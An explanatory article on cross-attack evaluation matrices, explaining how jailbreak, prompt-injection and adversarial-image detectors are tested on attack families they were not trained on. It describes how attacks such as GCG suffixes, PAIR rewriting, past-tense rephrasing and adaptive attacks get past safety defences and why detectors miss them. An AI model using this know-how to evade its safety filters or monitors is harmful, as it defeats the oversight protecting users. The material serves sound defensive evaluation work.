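# Cross-attack evaluation matrices: how defences are tested on attacks they were not trained on

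## What is a cross-attack matrix?

A cross-attack matrix is a grid of test results for a defence for a machine-learning system. Each row is a kind of attack that developers trained the defence against, each column is a kind they tested it on, and each cell gives the result for that pair. The grid shows how much protection remains when the test attack differs from the training attack. This matters because developers can train only on attacks already collected, and a system in use will face others.

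The attacks take several forms. An adversarial example is an image changed slightly, often in ways people can't see, so that a classifier mislabels it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) to produce content it would normally refuse to produce. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model should treat only as data, such as a web page or an email, so that the model will obey it.

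### Defences and attack families

A defence is a model or filter changed or trained to withstand attacks. Some defences are detectors, which score each input and flag it if the score passes a threshold, without changing the system they guard. Others are hardened models, which keep giving the right answer, or the right refusal, under attack without flagging the input. A common way to harden an image classifier is adversarial training. At each step, the developers attack the current model, then train it on the attacked images with their correct labels.

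Not all researchers draw the line here. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts detection with "prevention", meaning rearranging the prompt so that the model is less likely to follow a planted instruction. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of jailbreaks and defences, separates external defences, which filter a model's inputs or outputs, from internal ones, which include some detectors that look for tell-tale patterns inside the model. To read a matrix, it is enough to know whether the defence produces a flag or an answer, since that determines what the cells can measure.

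An attack family is a set of attacks that share a method or a source. Attacks made with projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts the pixels of an image step by step in whatever direction most raises the classifier's error, form one family. Attacks made with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of odd-looking text to append to a harmful request, form another. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), the families are datasets, so each row and each column of the matrix represents a collection of prompt injections. Researchers partly choose how narrowly to define a family. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, use twelve jailbreak families, three of which apply the same persuasive rewording technique with different LLMs. If a detector trains on one of those three and catches another, it has generalised to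 a different LLM's rewording but not to a new technique.

### What goes into a cell

For a detector, the plainest measure is the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. Tehabsim and colleagues set it in the usual way: they run the detector on a collection of harmless prompts and place the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, 5% or 1%, score higher. The detection rate for a family is then

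detection rate = (attacks in the family that score above the threshold) ÷ (all attacks in the family)

High is good. The figure means little without the false-positive rate beside it, because a detector that flags everything detects every attack.

Many papers instead report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs overall, a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss nearly every attack at the threshold someone would use in practice. Tehabsim and colleagues found this with MTK, a detector that reads the internal activity of the guarded model. On Meta's Llama-3, it reached an AUROC of 0.918 against SAA, a family of jailbreaks that add an adversarial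 suffix to the request, but caught only 0.2% of these attacks when the threshold was set for 5% false positives.

Both numbers can be true because the SAA prompts scored above most harmless prompts but below the few highest-scoring harmless ones, where the threshold is. On the older Llama-2, raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection of the same family from 11.4% to 100%. A matrix of AUROC values can therefore make a detector look much better than a matrix of its detection rates does.

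For a hardened LLM, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim against the defended system, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues count a jailbreak as a success only if the response both breaks the safety policy and serves the harmful request. They had 19 automatic evaluators score PAIR, an attack in which one LLM keeps rewriting a request until another complies, on the undefended model Vicuna-7B. The success rates ranged from 2% to 98% depending on the evaluator, so cells scored by different evaluators are not comparable.

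For image classifiers, the measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, so higher is better. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) reported it in an early large grid in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, with training attacks in the rows and test attacks in the columns.

Qin and colleagues count an injection as successful only if it both gets past the defence and takes control of the model, and they divide the number of successes by all the attacks tried. The attack success rate can therefore be lower than the share of attacks the detector misses, because the model may ignore some of them. If a detector misses 40 injections in 100 and the model ignores 30 of those 40, the attack success rate is 10%.

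### An invented example

Suppose there is a detector, defence X, and three attack families, A, B and C. The developers of X train three copies of it that differ only in the attack family they learn from. They set each copy's threshold so that it flags 1% of harmless inputs, then test every copy on fresh attacks from all three families. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks detected.

| | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
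|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 99 | 60 | 20 |
| Trained on B | 55 | 98 | 15 |
| Trained on C | 40 | 30 | 97 |

The top row shows the results for the copy of the detector trained on A. This copy flags 99% of new A attacks, 60% of B attacks and 20% of C attacks. If an operator installs it and then faces C attacks, it will miss 80% of them, with the same false-positive rate as for A.

The right-hand column shows how each copy of the detector performs on the same attacks, family C. The copies trained on A and B catch 20% and 15% of them, while the copy trained on C catches 97%, so this design of detector can recognise C after seeing examples. The top row alone cannot show this. Its fall from 99% to 20% could reflect C's absence from the training, C being harder to detect whatever the training, or both. The difficulty of C is constant within the column, so the gap between 97% and 20% is better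 evidence of the effect of unfamiliarity.

The diagonal runs from top left to bottom right, through the cells where the training family and the test family are the same. These cells are 99, 98 and 97, with an average of 98, while the six off-diagonal cells average just under 37. A developer who trained and tested on one family at a time would have only the 98 to publish. Some researchers try to keep readers from relying on the diagonal. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a detector for adversarial images, leaves those cells empty "to avoid overestimating intra-distribution performance", and *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* prints them in light grey. The reason to include them is that, without the 97 in column C, nobody could tell whether the 20 was low because the family was unfamiliar or because no copy of X can catch it.

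Transfer between two attacks can differ by direction, so two cells that mirror each other across the diagonal can hold different figures. Here, the copy trained on A catches 20% of C, while the copy trained on C catches 40% of A. Suppose every A attack ends in a string of gibberish, and 40% of them also order the model to ignore its rules. Suppose every C attack contains such an order, and 20% of them also end in gibberish. The copy trained on A may learn to detect the gibberish, in which case it will catch 20% of C. The copy trained on C may learn to detect the order, in which case it will catch 40% of A.

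Real matrices show the same asymmetry. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) tests a detector trained on one language model's text on text from another, so its rows and columns are text generators rather than attack families. Transfer was strongest between closely related models, with an AUROC of 0.95 when the detector was trained on text from a small Qwen model and tested on text from a slightly larger one. The paper suggests that text from weaker or less safety-trained models may teach the detector obvious verbal cues, which transfer to other generators more readily than the subtle cues in text from well-trained models.

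### Three claims that a good score might support

Someone who calls a defence "robust" may mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the defence catches new examples of an attack family it was trained on. The diagonal scores test this claim, provided that the test attacks are not copies of the training attacks, and in the invented matrix they support it strongly. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), which tests detectors for attacks on AI agents, describes its own scores of this type as a measure of how well a detector fits the collection of attacks, "rather than of generalization". To get the number that matters in deployment, it removes an entire family from the training data and tests the detector on that family.

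Only the off-diagonal cells test the stronger claim that a defence catches attack families it was not trained on. *Structural Representations for Cross-Attack Generalization in AI Agent Threat Detection* (2026) argues that a detector trained on prompt injections is of limited use if it cannot recognise the hijacking of an agent's tools, since deployments will face attacks that were not in the training set. Training on more families does not by itself show that a defence can do this. *NeuroTrace* (2026), on the detection of adversarial images, includes a detector trained on a mixture of all its attack families and then tested on each in turn. It warns that this does not test unseen attacks, because the detector was trained on examples of every family. Even an off-diagonal cell measures performance only on the family at the head of its column, so the 60 for B in the top row is weak evidence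 about a family D that is not in the grid. The 20 beside it is a reason not to expect a high score on D.

The strongest claim about a defence is that it withstands an attacker who knows about it and works against it. No cell in a fixed grid, on or off the diagonal, can establish this. Even in the matrix's best cell, the 99, one A attack in 100 gets past defence X, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only to find that one and reuse it. Tehabsim and colleagues state that their attackers submit published jailbreaks without trying to optimise them against the detector.

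In Kang and colleagues' experiments on hardened image classifiers, the attack program ran afresh against each trained model, looking for changes that would fool that model. This makes each cell a harder test than one filled from a stored set of attacks. But the testers still chose the attack method and the permitted amount of change beforehand, and a real attacker could choose something else. An attack designed or optimised against the particular defence under test is called an adaptive attack, and testing one requires a separate experiment.

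In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested one detector design in all three ways. They used a standard set of small photographs and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which looks for a small change that makes a classifier confidently wrong. The detector's AUROC on CW was 0.996 when it was trained on CW, 0.904 when it was trained only on PGD, and 0.786 when the attack also took the detector into account. You could not have predicted either drop from the first score alone, though the size of the second drop is only a rough guide because the 0.786 comes from a separate experiment with a different protocol.

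### Tables of attacks against finished defences

A table comparing finished defences can look much like a cross-attack matrix, but it has a different purpose. It lists attacks along one side and defences along the other. Chen and colleagues publish a large one, with 29 defences for Vicuna-7B against 19 jailbreak methods and an attack success rate in each cell. This is the right table for somebody choosing among existing defences, but it does not show what each defence was trained on, so a reader cannot tell which cells, if any, belong to a diagonal.

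One of the 29, C-AdvIPO, is a model hardened by adversarial training. An automated multi-turn attack called Morpheus succeeds against it 1% of the time, while simply putting the harmful request in the past tense succeeds 40% of the time. The table doesn't show whether this is because Morpheus resembles the attacks used in training and the past-tense trick does not, or whether the difference has nothing to do with the training.

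Some defences have no diagonal cell because they are not trained on any attack. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and in its simplest form it needs a threshold but no examples of attacks. In the same table, such a filter holds GCG to a 3% success rate but lets another method, LAA, succeed 63% of the time. Chen and colleagues take uneven results like these as a sign that defences often "overfit to specific attack distributions", but the table can't establish that. Overfitting is a fault of training, and they give a simpler reason for the filter's success against GCG, which is that GCG produces improbable text. A test for overfitting would train the same defence again on a different attack family and check whether the attacks it stops change, but an attack-by-defence table has only one row for each defence.

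## How is a cross-attack matrix built?

Training a separate copy of the same defence on each attack family adds the rows that a table of finished defences lacks. Most of the work is making sure the copies differ only in the attacks they were trained on. If one copy also had more training data, or flags more harmless inputs, its row will look better for reasons unrelated to transfer.

### Choosing the families

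Researchers can group attacks by algorithm, by dataset, or by the attacker's access to the target model. Grouping by access separates white-box attacks, which use the model's internal workings, from black-box attacks, which do not.

A drop between two cells is harder to explain when the cells use different datasets than when they use different attack algorithms on the same images, because two datasets may differ in topic, formatting and language as well as in attack method.

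What the detector can observe also matters when grouping attacks. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, the detectors read logs of what an AI agent did on a computer. The paper groups its 17 kinds of attack by the trace each leaves in these logs, which gives 12 groups, then combines these into seven families using a public list of threats from OWASP, a software-security organisation. Grouping by delivery route could have put the same malicious act in both training and testing, because an act such as running a shell command can start from a poisoned file, a web page or the user's own prompt.

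### Splitting the data

Before running any attack, researchers should split the underlying images or requests into a training set and a test set, and use the same split for every attack family. Otherwise the same request for bomb-making instructions could appear in a GCG prompt in the training set and a PAIR prompt in the test set. A detector that had only learned to recognise the request would then seem to have learned something common to both attacks.

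Some published collections of attacks cannot be divided this way. The released SAA jailbreaks all contain the same underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a version with 850 different requests. On Llama-2, with the threshold set for 5% false positives, the MTK detector caught 11.2% of the new prompts and 11.4% of the originals, so the single request was not the reason for its poor score. Without the suffixes, it caught 93.5%.

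Harmless inputs also need to be kept separate between training and testing. In the study of agent logs, the researchers held out harmless sessions from the same hosts as the held-out attacks, so that a detector could not learn in training what normal activity on those hosts looked like. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, checked 18 prompt datasets for overlap and found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless.

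### Training the copies

Each copy should train on the same number of attacks and the same harmless inputs, with the same amount of computing. Existing attack families are rarely equal in size. Tehabsim and colleagues' twelve test families range from 19 prompts to 500. If a detector trained on the family of 19 did badly, nobody could tell whether those attacks were poor training data or 19 examples were too few. The simplest remedy is to cut every family to the size of the smallest, or to generate more attacks for the small ones.

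Equalizing computing is more difficult for hardened models. Adversarial training runs the attack at every training step, and a ten-step attack takes roughly ten times as much computing to generate as a one-step attack. Two copies can train for the same number of steps but use very different amounts of computing, so researchers should state whether they held training steps or computing equal. The attacks should also be of comparable strength.

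### Setting the threshold

Tehabsim and colleagues write the rule for placing a detector's threshold as

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in C})

Here τ is the threshold, s(x) is the detector's score for input x, C is a set of harmless inputs kept for setting the threshold, and α is the false-positive rate the operator will accept. Q₁₋α gives the score that only a share α of the inputs in C exceed. Each copy needs its own τ because copies may score on different scales, but C and α should be the same for every copy. Because the formula uses no attacks, the test families cannot influence the threshold.

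Cells are hard to compare when their false-positive rates differ. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), which treats each dataset as a family, compares the accuracy of the JDPI detector with that of another classifier. When both were trained on the TomGibbs dataset, JDPI flagged 32.6% of harmless prompts on average and missed 26.1% of attacks, while the other classifier flagged 47.3% and missed 16.7%. JDPI may be better at telling attacks from harmless prompts, or it may just flag fewer prompts of both kinds.

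The harmless inputs in C should also resemble those the detector will receive in use. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false positives on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On prompts from real users, MTK then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless inputs, depending on the language model it guarded. On Llama-2, its average detection rate over the twelve families was 96.5% with this threshold and 57.0% with a threshold set on real users' prompts. Reporting only the 96.5%, labelled "at 5% false positives", would be misleading. The matrix should therefore include the false-positive rate measured on fresh harmless inputs.

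A small C can also make the threshold unreliable. With 200 harmless prompts, a 1% threshold depends on the two or three highest scores, so a different sample could change it substantially.

### Filling the cells and repeating the runs

The researchers now test every copy on every family. For hardened models, they should also include a row for the undefended model, because an attack may fail even without a defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections against AI agents, the fixed attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would seem to stop the attack.

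Each cell needs enough test attacks to give a reliable success rate. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 75 of 150 attempts succeed. The measured success rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. A gap of five percentage points between two such cells could easily be due to chance.

Evaluators then have to repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training and sampling. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 seeds on the language model Mistral, and its detection rate for SAA ranged from 0% to 100%. The seed controlled several things, including which test prompts the program drew, so they held the test prompts fixed and changed only the reference prompts that MTK compares inputs with. The range was still 0% to 100%, so a test with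 a single seed could have produced either figure.

A full matrix with k families and s seeds takes k·s trainings and k²·s evaluations. For example, six families and five seeds take 30 trainings and 180 evaluations.

### Stored attacks and fresh attacks

A cell's meaning depends most on whether the researchers replay stored attacks or run the attack again on each trained copy.

To replay attacks, researchers generate them once, usually against an undefended model, and give the same examples to every copy of the model. This takes little computation, and others can repeat it exactly. *JailbreakBench* (2024), an open benchmark of jailbreaks and defences, archives attack prompts for this reason, though it also accepts attacks adapted to a particular defence.

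A stored attack exploits the weaknesses of the model it was made for. Suppose researchers use PGD to create images that fool an ordinary classifier, then test a hardened one on them. The hardened classifier may label them correctly because it is robust to PGD, or because it has different weaknesses that a new run of PGD would find. A replayed cell therefore measures resistance only to a particular set of examples, and a fresh cell is needed to measure resistance to the method that produced them.

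A detector leaves the guarded model unchanged, so rerunning GCG against that model alone will produce much the same kind of prompt as before. The rerun is a harder test only if GCG also receives the detector's score or decision.

Fresh attacks take a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG, at its default settings, needs 256,000 forward passes (runs of the model on one input) for each request. For a GCG column with 100 test requests in the grid of six families and five seeds, generating the attacks once and storing them would take 25.6 million forward passes, while generating fresh attacks against all 30 trained copies would take 768 million. GCG can do well with far fewer steps, so researchers could shorten it, as long as they allow the same number of steps against every copy.

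Generating attacks against each defence can change the result. In the *AutoDojo* benchmark, many defences that stopped a fixed injection gave much weaker protection against injections generated to defeat them. In a few cases, though, the generated attacks did worse than the fixed one, mostly against defences that were already weak. A search for new attacks can miss one that is already known, so it makes sense to try both and count the more successful. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) takes a similar approach, reporting for each defence the highest success rate among fixed attacks and the highest among attacks that adapt to it.

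### Families that overlap

Two families can have different names and still share so much that the off-diagonal cell between them is nearly a diagonal one.

The training and test data sometimes come from the same generator. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* reports an AUROC of 0.95 for transfer between two Qwen models, and 0.82 for a detector trained on text from distilgpt2 and tested on text from Gemma, a less closely related model. The 0.82 is a better guide to how a detector will perform on an unfamiliar generator.

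Attacks can also share a goal. GCG is designed to make a language model begin its answer with a set phrase, typically "Sure, here...", because a model that starts this way often goes on to comply. AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak templates, targets the same phrases. Beyer and colleagues point out that R2D2, a model hardened against GCG, also resists AutoDAN relatively well but remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on the opening phrase. They see this as a leak from training to testing, since R2D2 was trained on the phrases that AutoDAN targets. PAIR differs from GCG in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that the phrases are responsible, but it is a reason to doubt that the AutoDAN result shows resistance to unfamiliar attacks in general.

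Before testing, Fomin merged two datasets, Mosscap and Gandalf, in which attackers try to extract a password from a model with the same standing instructions. He also measured the effect of leaving a similar dataset in the training data, using AdvBench and HarmBench, which are both collections of plainly harmful requests. His detector's accuracy on them was 71.1% when he held out one at a time and 44.6% when he held out both. The two contain only 920 of the benchmark's 105,000 prompts, so a general shortage of training data is unlikely to explain the drop.

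However, attacks with the same label do not always overlap. Fomin did the same with two collections of jailbreaks, and accuracy barely moved, from 70.8% to 69.8%. The best check for overlap is to remove the possibly related dataset from the training data and see whether the score falls. If it falls sharply, the two datasets belong in one family.

### Leaks through tuning and pre-training

Developers who keep an attack family out of the training data can still tune the defence to it by using its test results to choose settings. Fomin's detector reads a language model's activity at one layer and one position in the prompt. On BIPIA, a dataset of injections hidden in emails, code and tables, its accuracy ranged from 7.4% to 63.3% across the seven combinations of layer and position he tried on Llama-3.1-8B. Picking the best of these after seeing the results would be tuning on the test family.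 For Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin mostly avoided this by defaulting to the final layer, although an earlier layer did slightly better overall. For the other models in his main comparison, he chose the layer and position with the best total accuracy on the held-out datasets, so those scores are probably slightly too high.

A cleaner method is to choose the settings using only the training families. Tehabsim and colleagues did this for one of their detectors, picking its layer by cross-validation on the reference prompts. The choice of seed can also leak information about the test attacks. They found that, out of about 50 seeds, the ones supplied with MTK gave the best average AUROC on three language models and the second best on a fourth, but they drew no conclusion about how MTK's developers had picked them.

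Pre-training is harder to control because many detectors are built on a language model that was already trained. Fomin held AdvBench out of his detector's training, but he had no control over the pre-training data of Llama-3.1, the model his detector is built on. AdvBench dates from 2023 and Llama-3.1 from 2024, so that data may include AdvBench's requests or discussions of them.

Instructions can have a similar effect. In the study of agent logs, some detectors were general-purpose language models prompted to judge each session. The researchers removed the held-out family from the prompt's examples, but the prompt also drew on OWASP's threat lists, which they had used to define the families. A model may therefore have been given a description of an attack it had no examples of. This may be realistic, since an operator can also write descriptions of known threats, but it is a weaker test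 than using an attack nobody has described.

### Three ways to train

Researchers can train one defence on a mixture of all the families, or train on all but one family and test on the one left out, instead of training each copy on a single family. The table shows how much training each approach requires for six families and five seeds.

| Protocol | Trainings | Evaluations | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
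| Single-family grid | 30 | 180 | Transfer from each family to each other family |
| Mixture of all families | 5 | 30 | Whether one defence can handle every known family |
| Leave-one-family-out | 30 | 30 | Performance on a new family after training on all the others |

The single-family grid gives the most detail, but few people would deploy the copies it tests. A developer with six families of attacks would normally train on all six. Leave-one-family-out more closely matches that developer's situation when a seventh family appears.

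Holding out one family at a time is also more easily spoiled by overlap between families. If two of the six are near-copies, then whenever one is held out, the other is still in the training data. In the single-family grid, the same overlap produces two unusually high cells that a reader can see and question.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. The researchers held out each of four attack families from both training and validation, and AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks on average with no false positives. This result is hard to interpret because AdvGuard may have learned something common to all such attacks, or the four families may closely resemble one another. A single-family grid, which trains the detector on one family at a time and tests it on the others,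 would help. If training on any one family were enough to catch the other three, the families would probably be too similar for the held-out results to show much about unfamiliar attacks.

In mixture training, adding examples of one attack can make a detector worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA, then reset the threshold to give 5% false positives. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

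### NeuroTrace as an example

*NeuroTrace* ran several of these protocols on the same detector and kept the results separate. For each input, the detector reads a graph of which parts of an image classifier became active and how they are connected. The paper used six attacks on the classifier, which sorts small photographs. FGSM, PGD and APGD-DLR are white-box attacks that follow the classifier's gradients, while Square, SPSA and SIA are black-box attacks.

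They first trained a separate detector on each attack, using 800 attacked and 800 harmless images, and tested it on 200 new images of each kind. They then trained one detector on a mixture of all six attacks. Finally, they trained on the white-box attacks and tested on the black-box ones, and vice versa. The table gives the percentage of attacked images detected at a 1% false positive rate.

| Attack tested | Trained on the same attack | Trained on all six | Trained only on the other access type |
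|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.0 | 100 | 100 |
| PGD | 90.5 | 100 | 96.7 |
| APGD-DLR | 89.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Square | 98.0 | 100 | 96.7 |
| SPSA | 97.0 | 100 | 93.3 |
| SIA | 99.0 | 100 | 100 |

The column of 100s is the most impressive and the easiest to misread, especially because the original table labels its rows "Transfer". The detector had seen all six attacks in training, so the researchers describe the result as "multi-attack robustness" and don't call the detector "attack-agnostic".

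Only the last column tests attacks absent from the training data. The detector caught 96.7% of PGD images after training on black-box attacks alone, but 90.5% after training on PGD itself. This is odd because unfamiliar attacks should not normally be easier to catch than familiar ones.

Small samples may be part of the explanation. The detection rates in that column are all multiples of one-thirtieth, and the AUROC values fit the same pattern, which suggests that each cell is based on about 30 attacked and 30 harmless images. If so, 96.7% means 29 out of 30, with a 95% confidence interval from about 83% to almost 100%. Thirty harmless images are also too few to measure a false-positive rate of 1%, because a single false alarm makes the rate 3.3%. The training sets also differed, with three attacks for these detectors and one for the single-attack detectors.

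The six attacks may be more alike than they appear, because all of them could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers describe as relatively strong. A detector might respond to the size of the disturbance, regardless of which method caused it. Testing with smaller changes would help settle this, as would a full single-family grid, which would show whether training on PGD alone is enough to catch Square or SPSA.

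## Why is the diagonal so high?

To fill a diagonal cell, developers usually shuffle a collection of attacks, train on most of it and test on the rest. The two parts then differ only by chance, so a defence that has learned a general rule for the first part will do about as well on the second.

Diagonal cells are high compared with the other cells in their columns. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained image classifiers against pixel changes of different maximum sizes. At nearly every size they tested, the most accurate classifier under attack was the one trained at that size, a pattern they call "diagonal dominance".

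A bigger test set makes the diagonal figure more precise but no more general. Suppose a detector catches 9,640 of 10,000 held-out GCG prompts. The 95% confidence interval around 96.4% runs from about 96.0% to 96.8%, and more prompts would narrow it. But the calculation assumes that every prompt comes from the same distribution, so it can be used to predict the detection rate on more prompts from that GCG collection, not on PAIR prompts.

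### What the diagonal leaves out

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how far a classifier's error can rise when it moves from one distribution to another. They call the training distribution, with its correct labels, the source domain, and the new one the target domain. For a detector, the source could be a mixture of harmless inputs and GCG prompts, and the target a mixture of harmless inputs and PAIR prompts. Their bound is

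target error ≤ source error + ½ · divergence + λ

The source error is the share of source inputs that the detector mislabels. A diagonal cell estimates this term but not the other two.

The divergence measures how much the two domains differ with respect to a given class of detectors, such as all linear detectors. Any two detectors in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two fractions across all pairs of detectors. If only the source attacks contain gibberish, a detector that flags gibberish and one that flags nothing will disagree often on the source and rarely on the target, so the divergence will be large.

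The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single detector in the class can reach. If λ is large, no detector in the class works well on both families, so we can't expect training on one to produce a good detector for the other.

The proof is short. Let h be the trained detector and h* the best joint one.

1. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
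2. By the definition of divergence, they disagree on the target at most as often as on the source, plus half the divergence.
3. On the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, half the divergence, and the two errors of h*, which together are λ.

Researchers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better it separates them, the larger the divergence. Estimating λ requires labelled attacks from the new family, which a developer facing an unknown attack doesn't have. Within a matrix, the mixture-trained defence gives an upper bound on λ, since the errors of a detector trained on both families add up to at least λ.

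The bound is only an upper limit, so when the divergence is large, a detector may fail on the new family or may still do well there.

### A bound for unforeseen attacks

Ben-David and colleagues assume a fixed target distribution, but an attacker can alter each image to suit the classifier. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives a bound for this case. It describes an attacker by a threat model, the set of altered versions of each image that the attacker may use. The loss L under a threat model is the average penalty for the classifier's errors when the attacker picks the most damaging version of every image.

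Suppose the developers train against a threat model S and the real attacker has a wider one, T, which allows everything in S and more. Writing L̂ₛ for the loss on the training images under S, the total shortfall has two parts:

L_T − L̂ₛ = (L_T − Lₛ) + (Lₛ − L̂ₛ)

The second bracket is the cost of moving to new images under the same attack, which a diagonal cell on held-out images can reveal. The first bracket is the cost of moving to the wider attack, and the paper bounds it by

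L_T − Lₛ ≤ ρ · σ · V(T)

V(T), the "variation", measures how much the attacker can change the classifier's features, the numbers it computes from an image before choosing a label. It is the largest distance between the features of any two versions of an image that T allows, averaged over all images. The constant σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the output.

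Developers can't compute V(T) without knowing T. They can compute V(S), the variation under the attack they trained against, but this helps only if some fixed function of V(S) is always at least as large as V(T). Such a function need not exist. If S allows no changes, V(S) is zero for every classifier, while V(T) could be anything. Dai and colleagues prove that such a function exists for certain linear feature extractors and common limits on pixel changes. They leave the question open for neural networks, although their measurements on several hundred saved models are consistent with such a function existing.

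Their experiments also show that the diagonal can be a poor guide to the first bracket. They trained two classifiers of the same design against small pixel changes and penalised variation in only one of them. Robust accuracy on the training attack was 66.7% without the penalty and 67.4% with it. When the attacker could also use StAdv, which bends the image slightly, robust accuracy was 0.8% without the penalty and 34.4% with it. The penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.5% to 85.2%.

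The 2022 bound assumes that the new attacker can do everything the old one could. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) removes that assumption. It shows that the gap between a classifier's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of two average distances, plus a term for sampling error. Each distance is how far one of the attacks can move the classifier's outputs from its outputs on the original image. A developer can reduce the distance for the known attack in training, but can't measure the distance for an attack nobody has seen.

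### How tight are the bounds?

Domain adaptation bounds are mostly too loose to predict an off-diagonal cell for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) surveyed 25 of these bounds in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* and found that none of the original papers had computed the value of its whole bound. They list the bound by Ben-David and colleagues as intractable for neural networks, because nobody can search every pair of networks for the largest gap in disagreement. An approximate search finds a smaller gap, which could make the bound too low to be a guarantee.

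They then calculated four more tractable bounds on two tasks, recognising digits and reading chest X-rays. In their standard form, all four bounds exceeded 1, which made them uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 100%. Some became informative after the researchers used part of the training data to choose a starting point for the network and applied the bound to the rest of training.

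Even this required favourable conditions. The researchers built the source and target by mixing the same two image collections in different proportions, so any image that could appear in the target could also appear in the source. A new attack family usually breaks this condition, because a collection of PAIR prompts will contain practically no GCG suffixes.

Dai and colleagues say in the 2022 paper that the bound on unforeseen attacks "can be quite loose" and may predict the loss under a new attack poorly. These results are useful mainly for showing what a diagonal score omits.

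### Shortcuts

The bounds allow a defence to fail on a new attack family, but they don't explain why training so often produces one that does. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributes similar failures across much of machine learning to shortcuts. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on held-out data from the same distribution but fails on data that differ systematically.

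"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned their positions. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would have passed the first test. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, in part from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had higher rates of pneumonia than others.

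One program or one group of people usually produces all the attacks in a family, while the harmless inputs come from somewhere else. A defence can lower its training error by using any difference between the two, such as a stock phrase, the length of the text, the file format or the harmful instruction itself. In Fomin's benchmark, some datasets contain only attacks and others only harmless prompts, so a defence can label those inputs correctly just by recognising the dataset. More data from the same sources won't remove the cue. Geirhos and colleagues add that once a network has found one simple feature that works, the most common training objective does little to make it learn others.

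Some traces are genuine signs of an attack. A GCG prompt works because of its suffix, so a filter built only to stop GCG should look for that suffix. Relying on the suffix becomes a shortcut if the developers claim that the filter detects jailbreaks in general.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, traced a high diagonal to a shortcut of this kind. They studied detectors of AI-generated images using GenImage, a dataset with fakes from eight image generators, which serve as the families in its matrix. The detectors scored almost perfectly on the generator they were trained on and poorly on many of the others. The real photographs in GenImage were JPEG files, which lose detail in compression, while the fakes were PNG files, which do not, so a detector could separate the two by looking for signs of JPEG compression.

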